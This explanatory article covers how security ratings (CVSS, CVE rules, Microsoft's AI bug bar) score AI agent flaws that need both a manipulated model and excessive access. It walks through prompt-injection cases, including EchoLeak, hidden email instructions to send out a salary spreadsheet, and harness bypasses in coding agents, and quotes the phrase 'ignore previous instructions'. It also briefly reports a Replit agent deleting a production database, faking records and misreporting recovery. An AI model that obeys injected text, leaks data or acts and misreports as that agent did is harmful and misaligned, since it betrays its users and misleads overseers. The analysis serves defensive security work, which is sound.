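# How security ratings treat AI agent vulnerabilities that need both a manipulated model and excessive access

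## What the ratings measure, and why an agent attack has two conditions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output leads to actions such as reading files, running code or sending email. People who make, buy and defend software rate its security flaws by severity to help them decide which to fix first. Many attacks on agents fit the usual ratings badly because they succeed only if the attacker gets the model to follow hostile instructions and the agent has more access than its task needs. Vendors, standards bodies and researchers disagree about how to score a flaw that depends on both conditions, and the same flaw can be High on one scale and Critical on another. Some score the whole system on the standard scale for software. Others rate only the consequence an attacker can demonstrate, raise the score to account for the agent's capabilities, or rate the deployment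 (one customer's installation, with its own permissions) rather than the flaw.

### From report to score

A publicly known vulnerability usually has a CVE, an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. For instance, CVE-2025-32711 identifies EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with a single email. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker harms confidentiality by reading data without permission, integrity by changing data without permission, and availability by stopping the system from working for its users.

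Whoever finds a flaw reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that can assign identifiers. Often the authority is the product's maker. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the authority can reserve an identifier while details are outstanding, and it then publishes a record or rejects the request. The maker gets the first chance to assign an identifier, but if the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, has another authority assign the identifier. Under the same rules, products that were never publicly available should not get CVEs, so an agent that a company builds for its own staff will normally not appear in the CVE list.

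A severity score, separate from the identifier, indicates how bad the flaw is, and the numbering authority can supply it. Until April 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, aimed to score every submitted CVE, even if the authority had already done so. It then stopped routinely adding second scores because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 and its staff could not keep up (NIST, 2026). The pressure has not eased. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reported more than 67,000 new CVEs by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, with AI-assisted research speeding up discovery. The vendor's own score for an agent flaw may therefore be the only one on the official record unless somebody asks NIST for another.

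### What a CVSS score counts

A vulnerability's severity score normally comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based nonprofit that supports incident response teams, owns CVSS. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use, and they share the same ratings: 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 to 10.0 is Critical.

CVSS rates the technical severity of a vulnerability. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its size in a particular deployment. A flaw in a database server has the same base severity on a disconnected test machine as on the machine that runs a company's payroll, but the risk is very different. Exploitability, a narrower term, is how easily an attacker can use the flaw. It is one of the two components of the CVSS base score,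 along with impact.

To reach a base score, an analyst picks a value for each of a set of metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) has these:

| Base metric | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to get to the system | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker has to defeat a built-in defence | Low, High |
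| Attack requirements | Whether success depends on conditions of the deployment that are not defences | None, Present |
| Privileges required | What rights on the system the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High |
| User interaction | What a person other than the attacker has to do | None, Passive, Active |
| Impact on the vulnerable system | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the flawed product | High, Low or None for each |
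| Impact on subsequent systems | The same losses in other systems that the attack reaches | High, Low or None for each |

Two of these rows show the main changes from version 3.1. Version 3.1 has no metric for attack requirements, so analysts record every kind of obstacle under attack complexity. In version 4.0, attack complexity covers only security measures, such as a randomised memory layout, while attack requirements cover conditions that arise from ordinary operation, such as a race between two processes that the attacker has to win. Version 3.1 also has one set of impact values, plus a yes-or-no metric called Scope for damage that spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Version 4.0 drops Scope and has analysts rate the impact on the vulnerable system separately from the impact on other systems.

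The analyst therefore has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. In FIRST's example, a smart speaker and a database that serves only that speaker count as one system. A company file store that serves an agent and two hundred employees is clearly a different case. It is less clear whether a mailbox or calendar belongs to the same system as the agent that uses it.

A flaw in the NGINX web server's MP4 video module gets different scores in versions 3.1 and 4.0. To exploit it, an attacker needs some access to the machine, and must place a crafted file there and get NGINX to process it. An analyst writes the chosen values as a vector, a string of abbreviations that determines the score. For example, `AV:L` means a local attack vector. The 3.1 vector for this flaw combines that value with high complexity, low privileges, no user interaction, unchanged scope, and high impact on confidentiality,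 integrity and availability, for a score of 7.0. In version 4.0, complexity drops from high to low, attack requirements become "present", and the score is 7.3.

The formula behind the 7.0 matters for agents. Version 3.1 multiplies together numbers for the four exploitability metrics, combines the three impacts into a second figure, adds the two results and rounds up, except that a flaw with no impact scores zero. The NGINX flaw gets about 5.9 points from impact and 1.0 from exploitability. If an analyst set every exploitability metric to its hardest-to-exploit value and left the impacts alone, the flaw would still score 6.0. Version 4.0 replaced the formula with a table of metric combinations that experts had ranked, but its score still measures severity, not the probability of harm.

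The base score is only part of the system. FIRST intends it to reflect what is constant about a flaw across all its users, on the assumption of a reasonable worst case. Two further groups of metrics adjust it:

- Threat metrics, which version 3.1 calls temporal, cover what changes over time. In 4.0 the group has one member, exploit maturity: whether attacks have occurred, whether working attack code is public, or neither. With no information, the calculation assumes attacks.
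- Environmental metrics cover one customer's installation. The customer can overrule any base value and can state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter there.

One of FIRST's examples for the environmental metrics resembles the problem with agents. A service runs with administrator privileges by default, so an attacker who takes it over causes High impact on all three impact metrics. One customer runs the same service with reduced privileges, and that customer's analyst may lower all three to Low. The same flaw is less severe there because the service has less access. But only the customer can make this adjustment, and the NVD publishes only base scores. When an attack works only in a specific configuration, FIRST tells analysts to calculate the base score as though the system were in that configuration. The published score for a flaw that needs broad permissions is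 therefore calculated as though those permissions had been granted.

The metrics may also not suit AI at all. In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) argued that the exploitability metrics miss subtle manipulation of data, that the impact metrics miss bad decisions that leak or break nothing, and that a fixed score becomes outdated when a model's behaviour changes. Their argument was mainly about attacks on training data and classifiers. The second objection is somewhat weaker for agents, since an agent that sends out a customer list has breached confidentiality in the ordinary sense. The first and third still apply. A model may obey a hostile instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next, and CVSS 4.0 has no obvious way to score that. FIRST excludes the number of attempts from the attack complexity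 metric, and wrote the attack requirements metric with race conditions and network positions in mind.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Model manipulation means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions in place of those of its operator or user. The usual method is prompt injection, which puts the attacker's instructions in text the model reads. The attacker can type that text into the system, which is direct prompt injection, or plant it in a document, web page or email that the model will later process, which is indirect. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview,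 and the attack works if the model treats that line as a command rather than as data to be scored.

Older software has a similar problem, which engineers have largely solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the visitor's text separately, so the database can never interpret that text as a command. This works because a database treats commands and stored values differently.

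A language model has no such difference to rely on. It receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved document as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and it predicts each next token from everything before it. Developers can put tags around outside text, train the model to prioritize its operator's instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C says these measures reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. An attacker can get past a filter for the words "ignore previous instructions" by rephrasing them, and the possible paraphrases are endless. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and that designers should treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with its own privileges that an outsider can manipulate into using them on the outsider's behalf.

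OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of risks for AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

If every language model has this property, it is fair to doubt that it counts as a vulnerability in any one product. NVIDIA argues that a model's statistical behaviours, including susceptibility to adversarial input, fall outside the CVE definition, and that application designers have to deal with them. It compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the flaw lies in the application that lets strangers query it. An AI working group under the CVE Board, which has drafted guidance on when prompt injection merits an identifier, also places most of the problems in applications rather than models.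 The CVE program's rules bar a numbering authority from rejecting a report merely because the product involves AI, but they also advise against treating a condition with no security impact as a vulnerability, such as a chatbot that users can persuade to change its speaking style.

In practice, prompt injection flaws do get recorded as vulnerabilities. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* page for the relevant class of weakness, published by Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, lists 29 of them. In one from November 2026, logged-in users of a product called OpsTree REMS could make its chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions. That assistant had very little access. The same technique would be more serious against an agent that can access a company's files and send email.

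### What over-provisioned access is

An agent has over-provisioned access when it has permissions, tools or data that its task doesn't need. Examples are an agent that only needs to summarise invoices but can also delete them, and one that runs under an administrator's account because that was quicker to set up. An agent's blast radius is everything an attacker could read, change or trigger through it after manipulating its model. David C suggests estimating it by imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

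The definition measures access against the task, which is not always strict enough. An agent that answers email has to read email, including confidential messages, so this access is not excessive for the job, but it is far more than a stranger who writes to the mailbox should have. David C relays a stricter rule from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes text from that party. Few useful assistants could follow this rule exactly, since a reply to a stranger often depends on something the stranger cannot see.

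### The two conditions in a mail assistant

One example is a mail assistant, an agent that reads a user's incoming email and helps answer it. Any outsider who knows the user's address can add text to the model's input by sending an email. The assistant comes in two configurations.

- **Narrow:** the assistant can read one mailbox, and it can only draft replies. The user reads and approves each one before it goes out.
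- **Wide:** the assistant can read all the company's files as well as the mailbox, and it sends mail unprompted.

An attacker sends an email that looks like a routine enquiry but contains a paragraph, in white type on a white background, that tells the assistant to find the most recent salary spreadsheet and send it to an outside address. The model and the message are the same in both configurations, and we assume the model is equally likely to follow the instruction in each.

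If the agent obeys in the wide configuration, it searches the file store, attaches the spreadsheet and sends it without any employee's involvement. In the narrow configuration, it has no file store to search and can at most draft a reply that quotes other messages in the mailbox, which the user sees before it is sent. Some danger remains, because mailboxes hold contracts and password resets, and a busy user may approve a draft without reading it.

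If the model ignores the hidden paragraph, nothing happens in either configuration. The harm needs manipulation and access together, and as a first approximation the two multiply:

expected harm ≈ (chance that the model is manipulated) × (harm that the access then allows)

Suppose one hostile email in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the company $1,000,000 in the wide configuration or $10,000 in the narrow one. The expected loss per hostile email is then $10,000 in the wide configuration and $100 in the narrow one. The company could keep the wide configuration and still reduce the expected loss to $100, but only with a model that hostile emails manipulate just once in ten thousand attempts. Bringing either the success rate or the loss per success close to zero removes nearly all of the expected harm, whatever the size of the other. David C's advice to reduce the likelihood or the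 impact of an attack rests on the same reasoning.

The product is only a rough estimate. The chance of manipulating the model has to be "close to zero" across everything an attacker can send, not just for one message. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The factors are also not fully separate, because each new source a company connects to the assistant adds to what an attacker could steal and may also add a place to plant instructions. The wide configuration already combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

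The first factor does not strictly need an attacker, either. In 2025 a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to change anything, then generated thousands of fake records and wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Help Net Security, describing the case from OWASP's review, notes that a prompt injection would exploit the same permissions. Limiting access guards against both kinds of failure, but a better defence against hostile text would not have prevented this deletion.

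The CVE rules cover conditions that depend on each other, although they were not written for this particular pair. If one error causes harm only when another occurs first, the numbering authority should treat the two as a single vulnerability. The rules give the example of a buffer overflow that happens only after an integer overflow. Flaws that a vendor can fix independently should get separate identifiers, and a vendor can cut an agent's permissions without changing its model. But whether the permissions are a flaw in their own right is debatable, and an authority that cannot tell whether two issues are independently fixable should assign only one identifier. An attack on the mail assistant would therefore most likely get one record, with a single severity score covering both the model's susceptibility to manipulation and the access its tools have.

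## Position one: score the whole system with CVSS

One way to rate an agent flaw is to treat the agent as ordinary software and give the flaw a CVSS score. Microsoft and Google both publish such scores for their own agents. Supporters see model manipulation as only the attacker's way in. They think the flaw lies in what the surrounding software lets a manipulated model do, which makes it the kind of flaw analysts have rated with CVSS since 2004.

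A common scale also helps security teams decide what to fix first. A team that learns of one flaw in its mail assistant and another in its web server can at least compare their CVSS scores. Some formal obligations also depend on CVSS. According to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for version 3.1, the payment card industry's security standard requires merchants to show that none of their computing systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or higher. An auditor could not apply that threshold to agents if they were scored on a separate scale.

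### The flaw as a fault in the harness

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security firm Novee, argued in detail in 2026 that the flaw is in the software. Meged describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that turns the model's output into shell commands, file reads and network requests. The harness also holds the approval rules and tool permissions. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged called prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and located the vulnerabilities in how the harness decides what to trust. A harness may approve a command because the command only reads data, and a later stage may publish the output because publishing is the default. Neither decision is wrong by itself, but together they can put a password on a public web page.

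Meged tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These agents read and write code and can run commands. He attacked each one on its vendor's own public code repository, using default configurations. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore could not blame a user's misconfiguration.

Meged broke Anthropic's Claude Code three times, finding a new flaw after each of the first two was patched. The first attack ran code of his choosing despite 23 checks for malicious commands. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command shell, he got secrets out through read commands that the harness approved automatically. The third attack got them out through requests to a website that the harness trusted. In Google's Gemini CLI, the harness failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had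 set. In OpenAI's Codex, two stages of a workflow shared a workspace, and the second stage, which had more privileges, trusted whatever the first had left there.

The fixes are good evidence for Meged's view because both vendors could stop the attacks without making their models harder to manipulate. OpenAI split the Codex workflow into isolated jobs, and Google changed Gemini CLI's rules for trusting a folder.

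Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point reached a similar conclusion about agent frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build agents. They disclosed eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI and Google ADK. Vaughan (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, interpreted their main finding as being that the bug is the framework itself, not prompt injection. Wysopal, who has attended the same security conference for 25 years, noted in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* that the relevant questions are familiar: where untrusted data enters, what authority a component has, and which boundary controls a sensitive operation.

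CVSS already has a rule for libraries that affects how analysts account for excessive access. A framework can't be attacked until somebody builds an agent with it, so analysts have to guess what that agent will look like. FIRST tells them to assume the reasonable worst case, which means high privileges if a library could run with either normal or high ones. A framework flaw's score is therefore based on an agent with wide access. Anyone scoring a particular product built on the framework has to rescore the flaw based on how that product uses the framework, and a product that never calls the faulty function scores 0.

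Meged's account also raises a problem for this position. Each of Anthropic's patches closed the specific hole, and he does not fault them, but he could also tell from each one where the boundary had moved and so where to look next. He argues that paying a bounty for every bypass suggests the vendor has dealt with the problem when the underlying exposure remains. The same criticism applies to CVSS, which rates vulnerabilities one at a time, so three moderate scores in a row may all come from one design fault that nobody has scored.

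### Two coding agents on the common scale

Google's advisory on Gemini CLI, numbered GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, has the highest score CVSS allows, 10.0. The vector combines the easiest value for every exploitability metric with a changed scope and High impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. It looks like an ideal example of a manipulated model with too much access, but the text of the advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers two separate flaws:

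- When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, as in an automated build, it trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. An outsider who could put files in that folder could get code to run.
- In a mode that skips approval prompts, the program ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands. An attacker could exploit this through prompt injection.

The first flaw can be exploited without manipulating the model. According to SecurityWeek, the attack Novee described involved no prompt injection and no decision by the model. The CVE that Google published in June 2026 describes only the settings flaw and again scores it 10.0, this time on CVSS version 4.0 (MITRE, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows*, 2026). So the 10.0 is poor evidence of how CVSS treats an attack that needs both a manipulated model and excessive access.

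One of Meged's Claude Code findings is a better test. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a harness that had approved an entire website in advance, including pages that outsiders control. An attacker who got text into the model's input could use requests to that site to leak any data the agent could read. The attack needs both model manipulation and an overly broad permission, and its CVSS 4.0 score is only 6.0 (Medium). The vector lists high confidentiality loss in the vulnerable system, no impact on other systems, passive user interaction, and attack requirements as "present". The last value probably reflects the attacker's need to get untrusted text into the model's input, which the description mentions as a condition of reliable exploitation.

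The Gemini flaw's higher score is reasonable because it lets an attacker run code on the machine, while the Claude Code flaw only lets an attacker read data. But the order depends on whose scores a defender uses. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists scores from the version 3 series, with 7.8 for the Gemini flaw (*CVE-2026-12537*, 2026) and 9.1 for the Claude Code flaw (*CVE-2026-54316*, 2026). A team with both agents would patch Gemini CLI first if it used the version 4.0 scores and Claude Code first if it used the version 3 scores INCIBE lists. The change of version cannot fully explain the reversal, because Google's advisory had given the Gemini flaw 10.0 on version 3.1.

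### EchoLeak in the version 3.1 formula

Two public scores for EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, use the same version of CVSS, so it is possible to trace exactly where they part. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) has both vectors. They begin with the same four values, `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N`, and differ in the rest:

- Microsoft: `S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N`, score 9.3, Critical
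- NVD: `S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N`, score 7.5, High

The four shared values describe exploitability. The attacker works over a network, faces low complexity, needs no privileges and needs no action from the user. FIRST assigns a number to each value, and the formula multiplies them:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

The impact figure starts from the three losses. High counts as 0.56, Low as 0.22 and None as 0, and the formula combines them so that each further loss adds less than it would alone:

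combined loss = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

For Microsoft's values this is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1, or about 0.657. For the NVD's values it is just 0.56. The next step depends on scope, which is "changed" if the damage spreads to something under a different security authority, meaning a different mechanism for controlling access. With unchanged scope, the impact is 6.42 times the combined loss. With changed scope, it is

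impact = 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)¹⁵

and the final total also goes up by 8%. The term with the exponent is tiny here, and matters only when the losses are near their maximum.

The NVD's impact is therefore 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6. Adding the exploitability of 3.9 and rounding up gives 7.5. Microsoft's impact is about 4.7, and 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9), rounded up from the unrounded figures, gives 9.3. Changing the two disputed values one at a time shows how much each contributes:

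| Scope | Integrity loss | Impact | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 3.6 | 7.5 (NVD) | High |
| Unchanged | Low | 4.2 | 8.2 | High |
| Changed | None | 4.0 | 8.6 | High |
| Changed | Low | 4.7 | 9.3 (Microsoft) | Critical |

Scope accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.8-point difference between the Microsoft and NVD scores, and integrity accounts for the other 0.7. Microsoft and the NVD agreed on how easy the attack was, but differed on where the boundary around the agent's access lies and on what an attacker could alter through that access. Both differences are needed to move the flaw from High to Critical.

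FIRST's guidance can support either view of the boundary. In support of Microsoft's view, a mailbox or file store has its own access controls and also serves people who never use Copilot, so it seems to fall under a different authority. FIRST also gives an example that supports the NVD's view, in which an application already offers its users restricted access to resources shared with other components. An attacker who reaches more of those resources through the application does not change the scope, because "a valid path across the trust boundary" already existed. Copilot has such a path because it is designed to read a user's mail and files.

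Under the second reading, giving an agent excessive access can, oddly, lower the score. An agent that escapes from narrow permissions crosses a boundary, and this scope change raises the score. If the owner let the agent read everything, it can leak everything without crossing a boundary. The lost data still counts under confidentiality, but there is no scope change. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) keeps the same example as a case with no impact on a subsequent system.

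The NVD's vector is also identical to the one FIRST uses for a web server that reveals its administrator's password to anyone who sends the right request. An attacker might well log in with that password later, but FIRST tells analysts to score only the outcome they are confident the attacker can achieve. In this example, that outcome is limited to a serious loss of confidentiality.

Both analysts chose Network as the attack vector, but even that value needs some argument. EchoLeak fits FIRST's rule for Network better than its rule for Local. FIRST says to choose Network if the attack needs a network connection to succeed, and its example is a program that an attacker tricks into sending sensitive data to an outside server. EchoLeak also discloses information over a network. The Local rule covers a flaw in one component that is reached when a separate component receives malicious data over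 a network and passes it on. This rule might seem to apply because Copilot reads mail that a mail server has already received.

The difference between High and Critical may be less meaningful than the labels suggest. When FIRST fitted the version 3.1 formula to its experts' judgements, it accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination that should be High can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Microsoft's base score of 9.3, which is rated Critical, is at the top of that range. Its full vector also includes temporal values for a confirmed flaw with an official fix and no known attack code. These values multiply the base score by 0.95 and 0.91, which reduces it to 8.1, a High rating.

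### The mail assistant's two scores

The wide version of the mail assistant, which can read all the company's files and send mail unprompted, fits Microsoft's EchoLeak vector and scores 9.3. A stranger's email starts the attack, and no employee has to do anything. Leaking the salary spreadsheet is a High loss of confidentiality, and sending a message in the user's name is a Low loss of integrity. The scope changes because the file store has its own access controls and serves the whole company.

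The narrow version's vector is `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N`. The attacker still works over the network and needs no privileges. But the user has to approve the draft, the damage stays within the mailbox, and the attacker gets only limited information. Exploitability falls to 2.8 and impact to 1.4, and the total rounds up to 4.3, which is rated Medium.

The model and the email are the same in both cases, so the five-point drop comes entirely from reducing what the agent may do. That includes the roughly one point from user interaction, since the user is involved only because the agent lacks permission to send. The best argument for scoring the whole system is that the score reflects the agent's access, even though CVSS has no metric called "excessive access". FIRST defines impact as what the attacker gains by the exploit, and an attacker who starts with no access gains all of the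 agent's access.

The scores are less informative about the size of the difference. In the earlier example, the wide configuration's expected loss was a hundred times the narrow one's, but scores such as 9.3 and 4.3 don't reflect that ratio. Both would fail the payment card threshold of 4.0. An analyst who took the NVD's view of EchoLeak would give the wide assistant 7.5, which still ranks it above the narrow one but reduces the gap to 3.2 points.

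A further problem arises when customers can set up the same product either way. The base score assumes whichever configuration the attack needs, but FIRST limits this rule to reasonable configurations. A configuration is unreasonable if, for example, the customer has switched off security features or ignored the vendor's explicit warning never to use it. Without such a warning, every customer would see 9.3, including those with the narrow setup. FIRST lets vendors publish several base scores for one vulnerability when product versions, platforms or operating systems differ, but it does not mention permission settings. A vendor that publishes only one of several applicable scores must publish the highest.

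### One flaw or a chain of two

CVSS rates individual vulnerabilities, but some attacks use several in sequence. FIRST calls this vulnerability chaining and offers guidance on it, although chaining is not a formal metric. The analyst takes the exploitability values from the vulnerability that is easiest to exploit and the impact values from the one that does the most damage.

In FIRST's example, flaw B lets a remote attacker with no account run code on a system if a user cooperates, but its impacts are rated only Low. It scores 6.3 under the version 3.1 formula. Flaw A gives full control of the system to an attacker who already has a basic local account, and it scores 7.8. Exploiting B gives an attacker the local access that A requires. The chain therefore has B's exploitability and A's impact, and scores 8.8, higher than either flaw alone. FIRST asks the analyst to publish the separate scores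 along with the combined one.

The mail assistant has one vulnerability with two conditions rather than a chain, although model manipulation followed by misuse of excessive access closely resembles B followed by A. FIRST defines a chain as a sequence of vulnerabilities, and an attacker must be able to exploit each one to cause harm. Neither half meets that requirement alone. Manipulating a chatbot that has no tools and no private data causes no loss of confidentiality or availability, so its impact and score are zero unless the analyst counts the altered answer as a loss of integrity. The NVD does not assess vectors without impact, on the grounds that no CVE record should exist for them. Excessive permissions harm nobody until somebody misuses them, and an outsider can do that only by manipulating the model. Counting the two conditions as one vulnerability also agrees with the CVE program's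 rule for errors that cause harm only in combination.

Scoring this case as a chain would not change the number. Exploitability would come from the manipulation and impact from the access, and the wide assistant would again score 9.3. But customers would learn more from a chain, because the chaining guidance requires the analyst to name each link. A customer who sees excessive access listed separately knows that reducing it will help even if nobody can fix the model.

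A harness that ignores its operator's list of permitted commands has a defect that its developers can fix without changing the model, so an attacker who exploits it through prompt injection has arguably chained two vulnerabilities. Scoring the whole chain could give a different result from scoring the harness fault alone. An analyst who scores only the harness fault may count the need to manipulate the model as an obstacle, as appears to have happened in the Claude Code record. Scoring the chain would instead use the exploitability of the prompt injection, and that obstacle may disappear if the agent routinely reads text from strangers.

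### Harms that CVSS does not count

Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, accepts CVSS for many AI security findings but not for AI safety findings. Barlow's *Beyond CVSS* (2026) explains the division with two chatbots. The first has a tool for looking up orders, and a prompt injection makes it reveal another customer's order. CVSS can score this as a loss of confidentiality. The second produces hateful language on demand. Nobody has stolen or altered any data and the system still works, so the CVSS vector has no impact to record, however much the company's reputation suffers.

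Barlow adds that the harm in the second case depends on the audience. Hateful text in the marketing for a children's book is far worse for a company than the same text on an internal page. Intigriti therefore works with each customer to draw up a table for rating safety findings, based on the customer's worst-case outcomes. CVSS 4.0 has a Safety metric, but it covers physical injury that could follow from exploiting a technical flaw, and as a supplemental metric it does not affect the score.

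Most of this objection does not apply to the flaws at issue here. An attack that depends on excessive access does its damage by reading, changing or disabling something, and CVSS measures those losses. A chatbot that anyone can provoke into hateful language needs no access to cause that harm, and the CVE rules would not normally count it as a vulnerability. Barlow's own order-lookup example places attacks through an agent's tools within the scope of CVSS. FIRST also lets an industry add its own metric groups for other kinds of harm, as long as it leaves the existing metrics unchanged.

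Still, CVSS captures only part of the harm from some attacks. Suppose a hostile email makes the wide mail assistant send an insulting reply to the company's largest client. The attacker has learned nothing and every system still works. An analyst could record a Low loss of integrity, because the assistant sent a message that nobody at the company wrote. With unchanged scope, the flaw would score 5.3, whether the insult went to that client or to a mailing list that nobody reads.

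## Position two: rate only the consequence an attacker can demonstrate

The insulting email that scores 5.3 on CVSS could well be rated Critical under the table Microsoft uses to sort reports about its AI products. An analyst finds the row for what the attacker managed to do to another user, checks whether that user had to do anything, and reads off a rating of Low, Moderate, Important or Critical, without using a formula. A published table like this, which maps types of vulnerability to severity levels, is called a bug bar.

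Google, OpenAI and Anthropic apply much the same principle in their bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. Under it, a model that obeys a stranger counts as a security problem only when a researcher can show that the attacker gains something and someone else is harmed.

### Microsoft's table for AI flaws

The current version, Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, puts prompt injection under "inference manipulation", which means changing a model's response to individual requests without altering the model itself. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to click at least once. An injection that only lets the attacker influence the model's output has a separate row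 in the table and gets neither rating.

Microsoft's table does not define a privileged action. Sending mail from somebody's account presumably counts, because a stranger could not otherwise do it. The insulting email could therefore be Critical, regardless of its wording.

Microsoft gives some results of manipulation no severity rating. Under its definition, getting an assistant to reveal its system prompt (the hidden instructions from its operator) is not a vulnerability. For harmful content such as hate speech, Microsoft decides only whether the case is in scope for investigation.

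Access therefore affects the rating only by changing what an attack can do. An attack on a chatbot with no tools and no private data is not rated Critical or Important. If the operator connects the same chatbot to a mailbox and lets it send messages, the same attack is Critical, although the model is no easier to manipulate. The table has no row for permissions themselves, so an agent with far more access than it needs has no rating until somebody finds a way to misuse that access.

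The table hardly accounts for the difficulty of the manipulation either. Microsoft describes the table as guidelines and says it also considers ease of exploitation, but does not specify how much weight that factor carries. Fortune (2025) reported that the people who found EchoLeak spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, but an attack that steals data without a click belongs in the Critical row however long it took to find. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, later reported three similar methods under the name ReLeak.

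On the AI table, a single click is enough to lower a flaw's rating from Critical to Important. Microsoft's Windows bug bar treats clicking a link in an email or opening a file as normal use, which does not lower the severity. Only "extensive" interaction, such as typing in a web address or clicking through a decision dialog, can lower it, and only for certain types of flaw. Microsoft does not always lower the rating of an AI flaw that requires a click. It rated the SearchLeak attack on Copilot as critical although the victim had to click a link, according to SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*.

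### From changed behaviour to demonstrated harm

Microsoft once put less weight on the consequence. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the company's older bug bar that described threats to machine learning, such as corrupted training data and stolen models. The threat closest to prompt injection was "neural net reprogramming", in which an attacker uses a crafted query to make a system do a task its creator never intended.

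In 2023 Microsoft added AI-specific vulnerability types to its severity ratings. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* called the relevant type "command injection". To qualify, text injected into a prompt had to substantially change what the model did, for instance by making it perform a completely different task. Severity then depended on how the product used the model's response. Microsoft treated the case as out of scope if only the attacker saw the response, and rated the case more severe if other users saw the response or if the product used it to make decisions that affected them.

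In Microsoft's 2023 version, showing manipulated text to another user could raise the severity, whereas the current table reserves Critical and Important for stolen data and privileged actions. The 2023 version also listed system prompt extraction as a vulnerability, rated by how sensitive the prompt was, but Microsoft has since removed that entry.

### Access that an agent has by design

Under its Windows bug bar, if an attacker can combine a vulnerability with by-design behaviour to achieve a more serious class of attack, Microsoft rates the vulnerability at that class. For example, suppose a flaw gives an attacker extra privileges on a machine (elevation of privilege) and, combined with an intended feature, lets the attacker run programs there remotely (remote code execution). Microsoft would rate the flaw as remote code execution. This rule excludes an argument similar to one a vendor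 could make for lowering an agent vulnerability's rating, that the agent's tools worked exactly as intended.

The rule seems to suit the wide mail assistant. The hidden paragraph in the attacker's email only influences the model's output by itself, and the company bought the assistant to search the file store and send mail. Combined, the paragraph and these functions deliver the salary spreadsheet to a stranger, and the rule counts the whole attack as data theft. CVSS can lead to the opposite result because, on one reading of its scope metric, access that an agent has by design keeps the score down.

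The Windows rule is an imperfect fit because it applies only when there is already a vulnerability to upgrade. If a model's susceptibility to hostile text is just a property of language models, as NVIDIA argues, then the attack combines two by-design behaviours and the rule doesn't apply. The AI table avoids this difficulty because it counts an injection as a vulnerability if it produces a specific security impact, whether or not the model's susceptibility is a vulnerability on its own.

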